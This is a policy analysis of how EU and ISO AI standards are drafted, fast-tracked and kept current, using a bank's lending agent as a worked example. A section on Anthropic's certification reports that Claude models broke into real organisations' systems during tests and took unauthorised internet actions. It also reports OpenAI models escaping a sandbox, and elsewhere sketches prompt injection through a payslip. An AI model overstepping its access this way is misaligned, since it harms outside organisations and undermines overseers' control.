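EN 18286 went to a Formal Vote instead of taking the shortcut. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the vote came after JTC 21 had reviewed all the enquiry comments and the draft had been checked for whether it could become a harmonised standard. The vote closed on 11 June 2026. Under the procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Formal Vote*, a standard counts as ratified exactly one month after the positive result goes out to members, so EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July.

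The shortcut would have saved at most 171 days, the time between the end of the enquiry and adoption. Even if CEN and CENELEC had published EN 18286 on the day the enquiry closed, the 1,241 days between the Commission's request and the standard's legal effect would have been only about 14% shorter. The package didn't speed up the drafting either, because the working group agreed on its text on 14 October, the day the boards began their meeting.

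The other requested standards were further behind. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), an analysis by the law firm CMS, lists trustworthiness, datasets and bias as subjects of the fast-tracked drafts. In March 2026 JTC 21 circulated a working draft on bias for five weeks of comment. By July only one of the fast-tracked drafts, on logging, had a recorded enquiry date. The others might have been even later without the small drafting group, but there is no way to tell.

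The enquiry on the risk-management draft ran until the end of July 2026. If JTC 21 needed as long after the enquiry as it did for EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC would adopt the risk-management standard in mid-January 2027 and the logging standard in early February. Both would miss the target unless JTC 21 skipped the vote.

On 21 October 2026, three weeks into the target quarter, EN 18286 was still the only finished standard among those the Commission had requested. JTC 21 met in Winterthur, Switzerland, earlier that month, and a newsletter item listed by CEN-CENELEC described the work as on the "final stretch".

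### The dispute over consensus

Many of the experts writing the standards opposed the package. Critics thought it broke the standards bodies' internal rules, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*. Leaders of several AI standards then asked CEN and CENELEC to bring back the usual process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*. Committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, CMS reported.

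CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The Commission supported the decision. According to ETUC, Commission representatives also backed the measures at JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting a month later and repeated that the deadlines were tight.

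This reply understates the objection to the small group. Working groups can object to a draft they receive for final comments, but the announcement doesn't commit the small group to trying to resolve those objections, as consensus would require. An expert who had argued for two years over how to define bias could lose the argument without a vote or even an answer. But some of the objectors were leading the work that others would now finish, so they also had something to lose.

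The standards bodies have a better case on the vote, because national bodies could still reject a draft at the enquiry, and an expert who lost an argument in the working group could ask a national body to do so. But countries might vote for a flawed draft because companies need some standard, and then find that their comments did not change the published text.

Revisions would also create more work for companies. The firms that Kilian and colleagues studied estimated that they need about a year to implement a standard, so some might finish adapting to the first version when JTC 21 was already well into the next. CMS advised its clients to expect late changes and to concentrate on measures that would remain useful anyway, such as data governance, risk management, documentation and bias testing.

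### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, three months before the package, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about who writes the standards and how openly. The package made those questions more pressing, because a small group was about to take over some of the most contested drafts.

The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, and open up the minutes and working documents. It relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice: a 2016 ruling that requires the Commission to monitor the drafting of harmonised standards in detail, and a 2024 ruling that gives the public access to standards that have become part of EU law.

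The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and asked to inspect the European Commission's documents, with a deadline of 27 October (Anjinho 2025). In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had a duty to monitor. It said that seven officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 and that about a dozen officials had commented on every draft in a February 2025 review. But it refused to disclose the working documents, arguing that this would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards.

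The Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that transparency was a key principle of standard-setting and part of CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct. According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), participants are reminded of this code at the start of every meeting. Under the same code, participants must not reveal who else attended, or whom they work for, when they use information from a meeting without prior consent. This makes it hard for outsiders to find out which companies employ the experts in the small drafting group.

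In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission that its reply had clarified its role but had not made clear whether it could require more transparency during drafting. Anjinho also noted that the 2024 ruling had not settled whether the public has a similar interest in agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

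In a decision on 25 November 2026, announced two days later, Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho also suggested ways the Commission could push the standards bodies to be more open, but the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

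More openness doesn't have to slow the work down. Publishing agendas and minutes would take a secretary a few hours a month. Rules on balanced membership could take more time, because JTC 21 already has too few people who can draft standards.

Some academics propose a bigger change for digital laws, a "twin track" that would let the Commission preside over the drafting, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They argue that the current approach works well for making products compatible and for setting minimum levels of health and safety. The twin track would reduce the influence of powerful companies, but the Commission would have more work and would need officials with the technical skills to do it.

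### Lighter documents at CEN and ISO

CEN and CENELEC have long had types of document that are quicker to produce than a European Standard. They can publish a technical specification when technology is still evolving or when members can't agree on a single solution. A workshop agreement is quicker still and serves as a stepping stone to a standard. In guidance on these agreements, CEN-CENELEC advises that a European Standard may not be the best choice for technologies that aren't stable enough yet, partly because all national members have to adopt it. By that test, much of AI is a poor subject for a European Standard. But the quicker documents give no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. Harmonised standards do, and so do common specifications, which are technical rules the European Commission may adopt itself when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told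 the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning any common specifications at that stage, so the work stayed with JTC 21.

In November 2026, too late for EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC approved the European Agile Specification, a type of document meant to make technical solutions available more quickly. In the pilot phase, a committee was meant to be able to start a project without deciding what type of document it would produce, according to *Pilot phase for European Agile Specifications* by KAN, a German commission that represents occupational health and safety interests in standardisation. Under the original proposal, the new document could also have given a presumption of conformity.

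KAN opposes this. In *Accelerated standardisation processes at CEN/CENELEC* (2026), it argues that only full standards go through all the steps that the World Trade Organization's principles call for, so only they have the legitimacy to carry legal weight. The argument is persuasive for rules that protect workers or job applicants, who would bear the consequences of a hasty text, but weaker for test methods, which other laboratories can check by repeating them. CEN and CENELEC reply that the new documents would still rest on consensus. In a follow-up to a dialogue with the European Parliament, they also wrote that the Commission should share responsibility for delays by issuing its requests earlier and citing standards faster. For EN 18286, the wait between adoption and citation made up 8% of the total time.

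ISO's technical specifications skip the enquiry stage, so countries outside the committee don't vote on them. Under the rules in force until October 2026, the committee needed a two-thirds majority to publish one. They can still be slow, as TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI, has been.

A publicly available specification (PAS) needed only a simple majority in the committee, so a large minority couldn't block it. But it could last only three years, with one possible extension, before the committee had to turn it into another type of document or withdraw it. ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, came out in December 2024. Work on it was under way by early 2023, so it took close to two years or longer. Carmakers got a common text sooner, but it might expire within the life of a single car model.

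ISO committees can also skip the committee draft, which saves at least eight weeks of commenting plus the time needed to answer the comments. Amendment 1 to ISO/IEC 22989, on generative AI, may be an example. Its enquiry vote opened before the committee draft was due, so the committee either skipped that draft or issued it early.

National bodies approved the amendment with comments, according to ETUC, and it then stalled at the enquiry stage. Countries that can't comment early will comment at the enquiry, when changes are harder to make.

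### Starting from an existing text

Drafting takes most of the time in a project, so starting with a finished text can save more time than dropping a vote. ETSI, the third European standards body, did this for AI security. The UK government published a draft voluntary code on the cyber security of AI (unrelated to the AI Act's code of practice) in May 2024 and the final version in January 2025. By April, 11 months after the draft, ETSI had turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223.

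ETSI's members, mostly companies and other organisations, can approve a technical specification without a vote by national standards bodies. ETSI later put the requirements from one such specification through a national vote and published them as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The whole process took 20 months, about half as long as EN 18286 took from request to adoption.

The comparison favors ETSI because its task was easier. Security specialists already agreed on much of the content, and the text didn't have to match the articles of a law. EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and JTC 21 is writing a separate cybersecurity standard. The drawback of ETSI's method was that one government had chosen the structure and the main requirements before other countries joined in.

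The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a similar method with its "zero drafts". NIST writes a preliminary text, collects public comments, and hands the result to a standards body, which then follows its normal procedure. NIST announced the pilot in March 2025 and in July published an outline for a draft on testing and evaluating AI.

Zero drafts keep all the formal votes and replace only the early drafting, which for ISO/IEC 42001 took most of the 26 months before the enquiry. But a committee tends to edit the text it is given, and few members will have time to write an alternative. An assumption in NIST's draft may therefore remain in the standard because nobody started from a different one. Zero drafts also can't save time if the committee disagrees about the standard's purpose.

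The most radical way to speed up standards is for a company to publish a protocol first and seek agreement later. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data, in November 2024. In December 2025 it handed the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Google released Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets AI agents communicate, in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June.

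The Model Context Protocol had four dated versions in its first year. The original left out authorisation, which is how a remote server checks what a user may do. Its developers added this in March 2025, along with a feature that let applications send several messages in one batch, which they removed in the June version. Developers found both problems by using the protocol and fixed them within months, whereas reviewers in an ISO or CEN project could have raised them before publication.

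This works for protocols because developers, who suffer from the faults, notice them and can complain. But a rejected job applicant usually can't tell that the hiring software's test for bias was badly designed. And by the time a foundation takes over a protocol, so many products may depend on it that outsiders can change only its details.

| Route | AI example | Time taken | Step removed | Check lost |
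|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO technical specification | TS 25568, risks of generative AI | Still a draft 20 months after the proposal ballot opened | Enquiry | Votes of countries outside the committee |
| ISO publicly available specification | ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Nearly two years or more | Enquiry and two-thirds majority | A large minority's power to block |
| No committee draft | Possibly Amendment 1 to ISO/IEC 22989 | Unpublished after 32 months | One or more rounds of comments | Early objections from countries |
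| ETSI technical specification | TS 104 223, AI security | 11 months from the UK's draft | Initial drafting and national vote | Objections from national bodies, restored later |
| NIST zero draft | Testing and evaluation of AI | Outline four months after the pilot began | Initial drafting by the committee | Competing first drafts |
| Company protocol | Model Context Protocol | 13 months from release to foundation | Every step before publication | Outside agreement before use |

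### A stable core with separate modules

Modular design divides a standard into a core that rarely changes and parts that a committee can revise separately. Unlike the other methods, it speeds up revision more than first publication.

Standards for medical equipment have been split into general and specific parts for decades. IEC 60601-1 sets general safety requirements for electrical medical devices, and dozens of further standards add requirements for particular kinds, such as infusion pumps. A committee can update the rules for pumps without reopening the general standard. For ISO 3166, which lists country codes, a maintenance agency updates the list when a country changes its name, as North Macedonia did in 2019, and national bodies don't have to vote on a new edition. The 2026 ISO/IEC Directives also include procedures for standards in database form.

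Country codes are easy to update because few people dispute them once a country has changed its name. AI committees would have to update lists of risks, attacks and tests, and companies and consumer groups may disagree about every new entry. Test methods could be easier to keep in a database than limits on errors, because adding a method doesn't have to make an existing product unlawful.

AI committees use some modular design. SC 42 publishes its AI testing series in separate parts, including one on red teaming and one on text-generating systems. JTC 21 also split logging, transparency and human oversight into separate drafts. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 has an annex explaining how it relates to other harmonised standards, so that a company can keep its quality system and replace the technical standards around it.

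Splitting the work into separate standards means they have to be kept consistent. In its February 2025 review, the Commission found problems with how the drafts fitted together. JTC 21 has since set up a forum to find gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms across its working groups. If the logging standard uses a definition from the risk-management standard, revising one can force a revision of the other, which cancels the time saved by splitting them.

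The AI Act further limits the time saved. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, such as EN 18286:2026, so a revised part needs a new assessment and citation before it gives a presumption of conformity. JTC 21's risk checklist, which Portail Qualité lists among the drafts, is a technical report, so the committee can update it without waiting for the Commission. However, a company that follows it gains no presumption of conformity.

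## Content that stays valid when models change

Dividing a standard into a stable core and replaceable parts helps only if the committee knows which clauses belong in the core. It can find out by applying the same clauses to an old AI system and a new one.

Suppose a bank trains a classifier on its past consumer loans in 2022. The classifier estimates an applicant's probability of default from a fixed set of figures, and a loan officer makes the decision. In 2026 the bank replaces it with an agent built on a frontier model, accessed through the model developer's online service. The agent reads payslips and bank statements, asks applicants for missing documents, consults databases, and sends out offers and rejections. The AI Act treats both systems as high-risk because they assess people's creditworthiness.

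The clauses in the table come from ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) and three European enquiry drafts: EN 18286 on quality management and prEN 18229-1 on logging, both from iTeh Standards, and prEN 18228 on risk management, from CEN-CENELEC. The adopted version of EN 18286 may be worded differently in places.

| Subject | Clause | Classifier, 2022 | Agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Top management assigns responsibility for the management system (ISO/IEC 42001) | Applies | Applies unchanged |
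| Risk | The provider identifies risks, sets criteria for accepting them and reviews them (prEN 18228) | Applies | Applies unchanged, with far more risks to find |
| Changes | An unplanned change that affects compliance is a substantial modification (EN 18286) | Applies | Applies with a new interpretation |
| Logging | The system records events automatically (prEN 18229-1) | Applies | Applies with a new interpretation |
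| Incidents | The provider has a strategy for its duties on serious incidents (EN 18286) | Applies | Applies with a new interpretation |
| Suppliers | The organisation manages suppliers of AI systems (ISO/IEC 42001) | Applies | Applies with a new interpretation |
| Human oversight | The provider meets the Act's requirement for human oversight (EN 18286) | Applies, through a check of each score | Applies with a new interpretation, but a check of each result fails |

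### Responsibility and risk

Under ISO/IEC 42001, top management must give someone the authority to make sure the management system meets the standard and to report on how well it works. At the bank, this might be the head of credit risk. They could keep the job when the bank starts using the agent, though they would have more to learn.

The draft of EN 18286 requires a provider to review, at any point in a system's life, which legal requirements the system must meet. This requirement also applies equally to both systems. A bank that did this review in August 2026 would have found that the EU had just postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

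Under the risk-management draft, providers look for hazards in a system's intended purpose and in its reasonably foreseeable misuse. A loan officer might use the classifier's scores for business loans, which were not in the training data. An applicant might hide an instruction in a payslip telling the agent to approve the loan. The same wording covers both cases because it includes intentional and unintentional misuse. It also includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, so the bank would have to consider applicants who send their own agents to negotiate.

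The agent requires much more work because it can take actions that nobody at the bank thought to list, whereas the classifier can only return a wrong number. The draft also calls for "regular systematic review and updating" but sets no interval. A yearly review might be enough for the classifier, but the bank would need to review the agent whenever its underlying model changes.

### Changes, logs and incidents

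The draft of EN 18286 has a clause on changes to AI systems and uses the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change made after the system is on the market that the provider didn't plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

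The bank decides when to retrain the classifier, but the developer may update the agent's model without the bank doing anything. The definition still works because it doesn't depend on who makes the change. However, the bank has to treat the developer's update as a change to its own product, so it has to know that the update has happened.

The logging draft, also from iTeh Standards, requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Its examples of events include a temperature reading, a device switching on or off, processor use, and a change in the accuracy of predictions. These examples suit the classifier fairly well but leave out most of what matters about the agent, such as which databases it consulted and what it wrote to the applicant.

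But the examples aren't a complete list, and the draft defines an event as any change of state. An expected change that doesn't happen also counts, for instance if the agent never asks for a missing payslip. Another clause covers continually reassessing which events to log.

The draft's definition of traceability sets a more useful test, requiring that an authority be able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working and check that it matched the version on the market and kept to its intended purpose. For the classifier, the inputs, the score and the version number are enough, because running it again gives the same score. The agent may act differently when rerun, so its log has to include the steps it took.

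The European drafts also take their definition of a serious incident from the Act. It lists outcomes rather than technologies, such as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. If either system rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, the bank would have to report an incident.

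An agent can also do something alarming that causes none of these outcomes. For example, it might use a password it found in an applicant's email to log in to the applicant's account. Whether this is a serious incident would depend on whether it breached a duty such as data protection. The bank would be wise to record unauthorised actions internally even when it doesn't have to report them.

### Suppliers and human oversight

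ISO/IEC 42001 names managing the suppliers that provide or develop AI systems as a crucial process, and the draft of EN 18286 has a clause on the supply chain. The bank's main supplier for the classifier might be a credit agency, whose data the bank can compare with its own records, but the agent's most important component comes from a company whose training data and methods the bank can't inspect.

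Supplier control then mostly means contract terms, such as notice of model updates, access to a fixed version, and information about the developer's tests. A large bank may get these terms. A small lender has little bargaining power, so it could follow the clause as written and still have hardly any control over the model.

Human oversight is one of the Act's essential requirements, so the law leaves the method open. In 2022, the bank could meet it by having a loan officer look at every score. If the bank had made this a permanent procedure, it would fail in 2026, because the agent sends its decisions before anyone reads them.

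Only the rule that prescribed the method fails the test outright. The requirement still applies, but the bank needs another way to meet it. It could limit the size of loans the agent may approve, have a person confirm every rejection, and make sure staff can stop the agent at any time.

### Why these clauses last

Most of these clauses require an organisation to find and deal with its own risks, but let it choose the technical means. ISO/IEC 42001 states in its introduction that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and lets organisations combine other frameworks with their own experience.

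The draft of EN 18286 also leaves the choice of technical means open. A provider can show that it meets an essential requirement by using harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or a solution of its own. The draft's example is a fall-detector maker that relies on a method it developed from its own risk assessment. The company needs a new method when the technology changes, but the clause does not have to change.

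Many of the ideas are also much older than generative AI. The risk-management draft takes its definition of a risk management file, the set of records that the process produces, from a 2019 standard for medical devices, and its definition of a procedure from a 2015 vocabulary for quality management in any industry. Such standards deal with failures common to all kinds of organisation, like nobody being in charge or a supplier making a change that nobody noticed, and these don't depend on which model a company uses.

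### The objection that they ask too little

A clause that fits every model may last because it requires little of any of them. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose the scope of its management system and set its own criteria for acceptable risk. It also lets the organisation leave out controls if it lists the ones it uses and gives reasons for omitting the others. The risk-management draft requires objective criteria "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two banks could both follow the process correctly even if one accepted an agent that wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred and the other accepted an agent that wrongly rejects one in twenty.

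This objection has less force against the European standards than against ISO/IEC 42001. Under the risk-management draft, providers should take account of the state of the art when they judge whether a system is fit for the market, so a bank would have trouble defending an error rate that its competitors had long since improved on. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the draft's enquiry, that EN 18286 may not let providers select from a list of controls as ISO/IEC 42001 does. Quality in EN 18286 also means compliance with the Act, so a provider with tidy procedures but a discriminatory product would not have achieved it.

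According to Smith, though, providers of most high-risk systems can assess their own quality management. Outside assessors must examine it for certain biometric systems, which identify people by physical features. The bank could therefore decide for itself that its procedures were good enough, and an authority might look at them only after something had gone wrong.

### What Anthropic's certificate covered

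Frontier model developers have also started to seek certification. On 13 January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that it was one of the first to hold an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, issued by the certification body Schellman. It described the certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, including "rigorous testing and monitoring".

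The announcement refers to Anthropic's AI management system as a whole and doesn't name any products. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) includes the certificate but doesn't give its scope.

Other companies are more specific. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, names the four services its certificate covers, and Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* page names three products. The standard also requires Anthropic to document its scope, but the company's public descriptions don't specify whether that includes research models or pre-release tests.

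On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model that Anthropic didn't intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is normal when measuring what a model can do.

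A fourth incident came to light in August. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to a later assessment from Anthropic (2026). The company had first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found those tests while preparing transcripts for METR.

#### What an audit could have caught

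Salesforce says ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are valid for three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year. If Anthropic's certificate follows this cycle, a surveillance audit would have been due around January 2026, the month of the earliest known incident.

An auditor whose scope included the tests could have asked who was responsible for keeping the test environment offline, whether the contract with the partner covered this, and where the company recorded its checks. Missing answers would have pointed to the misunderstanding. The risk-management draft has clauses on test plans and on monitoring tests, and distinguishes simulated testing from testing in real-world conditions. Checking that a simulated test really is simulated would be as useful in ten years as it is now, whatever the model.

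An auditor probably couldn't have predicted how the models would behave. Auditors sample records, and even a search of 141,000 transcripts missed some of the relevant ones. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, had no findings, but such an audit doesn't test how Amazon's AI services behave.

Whether better procedures would have been enough depends partly on what caused the incidents. According to The Decoder, in July Anthropic attributed them to infrastructure and operational errors, not alignment failures, because the models had reasonably assumed they were in a simulation. Anthropic also thought that a prompt listing the off-limits systems might have prevented them all. If Anthropic is right, process rules address the real cause.

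By September the company had changed its view and judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, traces all four incidents to the partner's misconfiguration but also criticises the models' reasoning.

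A separate incident supports the later view. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so correcting a connection error would not have prevented these actions. A standard meant to rule out such behaviour would have to set requirements for the model itself.

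#### What process rules do after a failure

Process rules can still help after something goes wrong, because they make a company record the failure and correct its cause. ISO/IEC 42001 has a clause on corrective action, which it defines as removing the cause of a failure to meet a requirement and preventing the failure from happening again.

Anthropic's response followed this pattern in several ways. It reviewed old transcripts, notified the affected organisations, published its findings and revised its explanation when it learned more. It could find the January incident in August only because it had kept the transcripts. But developers also keep transcripts for research, so the standard may not have influenced Anthropic's decision to keep them.

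The routine checks also seem to have missed the problem for months. Anthropic found it in a review that it started after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment.

The duty to correct is also limited because ISO/IEC 42001 applies it to failures to meet requirements, and a company sets many of the requirements on its models itself. If a developer has no rule against models entering outside systems during tests, a break-in might not count as a failure. The European standard is stricter on this point because its requirements come from the law, but the Act's high-risk rules don't apply to a developer's tests of an unreleased general-purpose model.

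### Whether definitions survive

Definitions in a standard may go out of date quickly, since ISO and IEC began amending their AI terminology standard 15 months after publishing it. Three terms from the AI Act, which the European drafts reuse almost word for word, have lasted to different degrees.

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input what to produce. The output may be a prediction, a recommendation, a decision or content, and it can affect a physical or virtual environment. "Content" covers generative models, and the bank's agent makes decisions that have effects in a virtual environment. The Commission's 2021 proposal tied the definition to a list of programming techniques in an annex, which lawmakers dropped before adopting the Act. That version would probably have become outdated sooner, because the final definition depends on what a system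 does rather than how developers build it.

The definition of "provider" did need changing for generative models. In the 2021 proposal, a provider was someone who developed an AI system or had one developed. The final Act adds those who develop general-purpose AI models, so both the bank and the model's developer are providers, with different duties.

Agents haven't required another change, but they make the term harder to apply. Suppose the bank buys a general office assistant and staff start using it to assess loan applications. The drafts note that a company using a system can count as its provider in certain circumstances. Under the Act, these include giving the system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The bank could become a provider without realizing it, even though it built nothing.

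#### Substantial modification

"Substantial modification" is the weakest of the three. The 2021 proposal covered any change that affected a system's compliance or intended purpose. The final Act leaves out changes that the provider planned for in the initial conformity assessment, but lawmakers seem to have had a different kind of system in mind, one that keeps learning after it is on the market. Under a passage in the Act's preamble, which DATUREX (2024) reproduces, changes from this learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. A change of software architecture, however, can turn the product into a new system that needs a new conformity assessment.

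Replacing one frontier model with another fits neither description well, because the new model hasn't learned from use in the product and the bank can't assess a model before it exists.

On a strict reading, the bank needs a new assessment each time a model replacement affects compliance, which could mean several a year. A looser reading would let the bank plan for replacements in its first assessment and specify the tests each new model must pass. This would be more practical, but its safety would depend on how good the tests are.

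CERRE's report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) treats changes that affect compliance separately from changes of intended purpose. An agent's intended purpose can change without a new model. If the bank gives the agent access to another database so that it can alter the repayment terms of existing loans, that access alone may change the system's purpose.

#### Terms copied from older standards

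The draft of EN 18286 also takes technical terms from the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard for AI. That standard defines a prediction as the "primary output" of an AI system and treats actions as additional outputs that may follow. Its example of a machine-learning model is a straight-line equation. Its notes extend "prediction" to include creating synthetic images, so the term still works for generative models, though awkwardly. For agents the order is backwards, since their actions are the main point. The poor fit matters most where a requirement or example uses the word, as when the logging draft mentions the accuracy of predictions.

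ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989 by date, and under its own rules only the cited edition applies. The amendment on generative AI will therefore not automatically become part of ISO/IEC 42001 when it is published. Unless SC 42 updates the reference, companies seeking certification will still use definitions written before ChatGPT's release.

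## Content that goes out of date

The clauses that last aren't enough to determine whether the bank's lending agent makes too many mistakes. That requires content about the technology itself, such as test methods, numerical limits and known attacks. A formula for the share of wrong answers can stay useful for decades, but a list of attacks may be incomplete before the committee finishes writing it.

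### Robustness tests for neural networks

SC 42's ISO/IEC 24029 series covers robustness, a network's ability to maintain its performance when conditions change. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), surveys existing methods. Its example performance measures are for networks that classify inputs or estimate values between known points.

Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which end in a mathematical proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. To use them, a tester must specify exactly how the network should respond to a change in its input. The bank could do this for its old classifier by requiring, for example, that an extra euro of income never lowers an applicant's score. Nobody can write such a specification for every letter an agent might send, and the proof tools work only on networks far smaller than a frontier model.

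Part 3, a draft from ISO (2025), uses statistics instead. Its ballot closed in spring 2026. The tester describes the conditions in which the network will work, lists the disturbances it is likely to meet and sets a limit in advance. The main method then compares two measurements:

drop = performance in normal conditions − performance in disturbed conditions

If the classifier is right in 92% of cases normally and in 89% when the forms contain typing errors, its accuracy drops by three percentage points. With a limit of five points, it counts as robust. The bank chooses the limit itself, taking into account the task and good practice. A classifier that was right only 60% of the time in both conditions would also pass, so the bank needs to set a minimum accuracy as well.

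Another method changes many inputs, for example by swapping neighbouring letters, and counts how often the output changes when it shouldn't. This still works when the agent has to give one short answer, such as the net pay on a payslip.

The draft's discussion of agents concerns reachability, its term for whether an agent can end up in certain states, such as having paid out a loan that nobody approved. The draft warns that tests can miss some sequences of actions that lead to these states, especially when the agent's environment reacts unpredictably. It therefore recommends statistical tests only where the range of possible outputs is small enough.

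The lending agent doesn't meet that condition. Even if it chose among only ten actions at each of 20 steps, there would be 10^20 possible sequences, and a laboratory testing a million of them per second would need about three million years. The real agent also exchanges free text with applicants.

### Tests for language and vision

ISO/IEC 23282 will specify how to evaluate systems that process language. The Finnish consultation on the draft (ISO, 2026) ran from 6 September to 4 November 2026. The contents list of the German edition (DIN, 2026) includes dozens of tasks, from identifying a language to lip-reading, with measures for each.

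Many of these measures are much older than today's models. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002 for machine translation, counts the short runs of words that a text shares with a human-written reference. If the reference letter reads "We cannot offer you this loan" and the agent writes "We can offer you this loan", five of the six words match, but the applicant gets the opposite answer.

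The draft also includes newer measures that use language models to compare meaning, and methods for collecting human ratings. But it has no heading about agents. The closest material is a clause of about two pages on systems with several components. The draft has less than a page on generating source code, which is one of the main things companies use agents for.

ISO/IEC 26200, a project on evaluating large language models, is closer to frontier models but has only just begun. According to ETUC, ISO and IEC had approved the project by February 2026. With a 36-month timeframe, the standard would appear in early 2029. In June, ISO's work programme for SC 42 did not yet list it.

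The European draft on computer vision reached the enquiry stage on 19 March 2026, five months behind schedule, according to CEN's *prEN 18281* (2026). It defines about 40 measures, and one of the best known is intersection over union, which measures how closely a system's predicted box for an object matches the correct one. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

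Unlike geometry, a measure that relies on a particular model can go out of date. Fréchet Inception Distance rates generated images by running them and real images through an existing neural network and comparing the statistics of the results. The network is usually Inception V3, which Google researchers published in 2015. The draft describes the measure as useful for training generative adversarial networks, a design that most leading image generators no longer use.

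References to other standards can go out of date even faster. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18281* (2026) refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for assessing robustness, but that number is now assigned to the draft on transparency.

The vision draft describes its results as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" and warns that they don't guarantee stable performance elsewhere. The bank could use it to learn how well the agent finds the salary box on a photographed payslip, but not whether the agent then makes the right decision.

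Good scores on single steps are also weak evidence that an agent can complete a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself completes a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Agents do notice some of their mistakes, so the true figure may be higher, but testers can only find out by running the whole task several times, because the agent may act differently each time. In 2024 researchers at the software company Sierra proposed counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in every one of a set number of attempts. A test like this would also have to check for side effects, such as a message sent to the wrong applicant.

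METR's time horizon does use whole tasks, but models keep outgrowing them.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is most useful while models get a moderate share of it right. Once the best models get almost everything right, it can no longer distinguish between them. The table shows how long this took for three well-known benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPQA has science questions that are hard even for people with doctorates, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems.

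| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3, 44%, September 2020 | GPT-4, 86%, March 2023 | 30 |
| GPQA | GPT-4, 39%, November 2023 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94%, February 2026 | 27 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o, 33%, August 2024 | Claude Mythos Preview, 94%, April 2026 | 20 |

The GPQA scores are only roughly comparable, because developers now report results on a more carefully checked subset. The highest meaningful score on a benchmark can also be below 100%. A 2024 review of MMLU found errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so a model that scored much above 93% would have to match wrong answers in the answer key.

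Each of these periods is shorter than the 40 months it took to draft ISO/IEC 42001. Drafting began less than two weeks before MMLU was released. If the committee had written MMLU into the standard as a demanding test, it would no longer have been demanding by publication, because GPT-4 had come close to the top score nine months earlier.

A standard usually sets a minimum, so it doesn't have to rank the best models. A test that every good product passes can still catch a bad one, as a brake test does for cars. A saturated benchmark would be enough for that, provided that a pass still means what it used to.

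#### Contaminated test data

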